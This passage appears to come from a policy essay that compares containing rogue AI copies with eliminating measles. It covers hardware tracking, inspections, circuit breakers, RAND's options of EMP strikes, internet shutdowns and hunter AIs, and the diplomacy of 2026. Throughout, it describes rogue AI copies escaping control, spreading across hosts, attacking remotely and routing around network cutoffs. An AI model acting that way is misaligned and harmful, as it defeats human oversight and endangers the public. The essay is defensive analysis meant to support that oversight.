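The most important difference is that a rogue AI copy can do harm from abroad. Measles in Guatemala cannot hurt a child in Canada until somebody carries it there. An AI copy in one country can break into a hospital's computers in another, or defraud its patients, without running on a machine there. Sourbut treats breaking in as a separate type of rogue activity from full escape. Ordinary cyberattacks can also do a lot of damage from a distance. Britain's government suspects that AI tools enabled a recent attack on its Department for Work and Pensions, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), though the document gives no sign that a rogue copy was responsible.

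A group of countries could therefore keep its territory clear of rogue AI and still suffer much of the damage that rogue AI can do over a network. Clearance would still help by denying rogue copies the hardware in those countries. If the group had 90% of the world's suitable chips, the copies would have at most the remaining tenth to work with. Clearing a territory would be more like closing most of the ports to pirates than vaccinating a population, because the pirates could still raid the coast but would have fewer places to fit out ships.

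### Where AI is easier than measles

Large models need scarce hardware, and Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers. Governments could therefore track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. By contrast, no health ministry has ever had a complete list of people susceptible to measles or been able to control how many there would be.

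Barnett suggests that inspectors could check a country's claims about its data centres using satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip sales. Future chips could also report their location through a mechanism that owners cannot switch off. Governments may refuse to open military sites, but there is some precedent for intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

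Officials can also cut off some copies at once. A cloud company can close a customer's account the same day, while raising a population's immunity to measles takes weeks at best. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, for accidents in which AI systems get out of hand without intending to resist. Against an AI that does resist, restrictions would steadily tighten and stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. A quick response would probably help most soon after an escape, when even a highly capable system still depends on a few identifiable machines.

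These advantages mostly apply to large models, and they may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The hardware requirements for running one may fall more slowly, but small models have been catching up fast. Inspecting data centres would do little to stop a dangerous model that could run on a laptop.

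### Comparing the remedies

A country can defend itself at home, cut its connections with places where copies survive, or try to get other governments to remove them. These remedies work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Arrivals | R at home | Attacks from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and control of hardware at home | Little effect | Lower | Little effect |
| Cutting connections | Fewer | Little effect | Fewer while the cut lasts |
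| Helping or pressing other states | Fewer | Little effect | Fewer |

Keeping R below 1 at home is the only one of these that depends mainly on the country's own decisions. R is the number of hosts a copy gains per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to find that copy, so moderate improvements in both multiply. If a government halves each, an R of 2 becomes 0.5.

Cutting connections could interrupt an attack from abroad, which stronger controls on domestic hardware might not do. But trade, banking and family calls use the same networks, and a copy of the AI could route its traffic through a third country. A cutoff makes more sense as an emergency measure for a few days than as a permanent policy.

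Cooperation with other states looks like the best option in theory because it reduces both arrivals and attacks. Barnett thinks a few uncooperative states might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, unless they had too many untracked chips. But the weakest-link problem is worse for rogue AI than for measles, because hardly any government wants measles, while some might tolerate rogue copies that mostly attacked their rivals.

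Nobody has the authority to overrule such a government. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that no party could enforce a shutdown on an open network once a population of copies had established itself there. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a deeply entrenched AI would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

A country near the threshold should probably spend at home first, as with measles, if its only aim is to keep its territory clear. If the aim is to prevent harm, work abroad becomes worthwhile much sooner, because rogue AI abroad could attack remotely even if R at home were zero.

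### RAND's study of global measures

If persuasion and pressure failed, a government might consider acting on the whole world at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examines three ways of doing so. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. It covers only measures that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone.

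One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Portugal. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

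Another is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers in three forms. The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes they announce to other networks, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. An attack on the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be more feasible. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate its root servers have their headquarters in US territory. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

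Physically disconnecting the whole internet quickly enough to be useful would be impossible. By one count there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and over 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would likely disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it and organise that work without the internet.

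The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would search for rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer finds these tools relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter under strict human control might be too constrained to win, and one without such control could become a second rogue AI. The hunter would, however, have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. Gruetzemacher would use these tools mainly to finish off an AI that other measures had already contained, because they would not immediately cut off the infrastructure it depends on.

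Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore more important. The first conclusion is persuasive for one country acting alone in a hurry. It applies less to regional clearance, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which cooperating countries would probably use most. Vermeer expects advance planning to make such local and national responses more effective.

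### How far diplomacy reaches

None of the main international AI agreements of 2026 appears to require a country to search for rogue copies, report them or admit inspectors. The broadest is *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 group of large economies issued in September and which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. All members, including China and Russia, backed it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). They agreed to be cautious about creating new regulators, but TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that major differences over oversight and safety remained.

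The United States and China went somewhat further later that month, agreeing to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Either government could use the channel to warn the other about a rogue copy, but the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe no duty to act on a warning.

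Even a simple channel could be useful, because a government under attack may not know whether it faces a rogue AI or a foreign state. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second round, set about a week later. Correct attribution proved key to shaping the international response. A quick, credible denial from another government might prevent a dangerous mistake.

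In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Britain has proposed a more ambitious agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

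- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This could help a government that wanted to find rogue copies but lacked the skills. The institute acknowledges that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

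These aims mostly concern developers, who can be held responsible for their models. They might reduce the number of escapes, but they would do little about a copy that nobody controls. To deal with such copies, governments would also need to agree on a duty to search, a definition of a cleared country and a deadline for acting on another country's report. In the Americas, governments took 22 years to get from a resolution on measles to verified elimination, even with PAHO coordinating the work.

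Even the more modest compact faces obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and very tight deadlines. When Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at an earlier G20 summit, Deccan Herald noted that the United States had already rejected centralised international control. Barnett thinks an agreement to restrain AI could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. Such an agreement would cover most of the world's AI hardware, but rogue copies could still operate from countries that stayed out.
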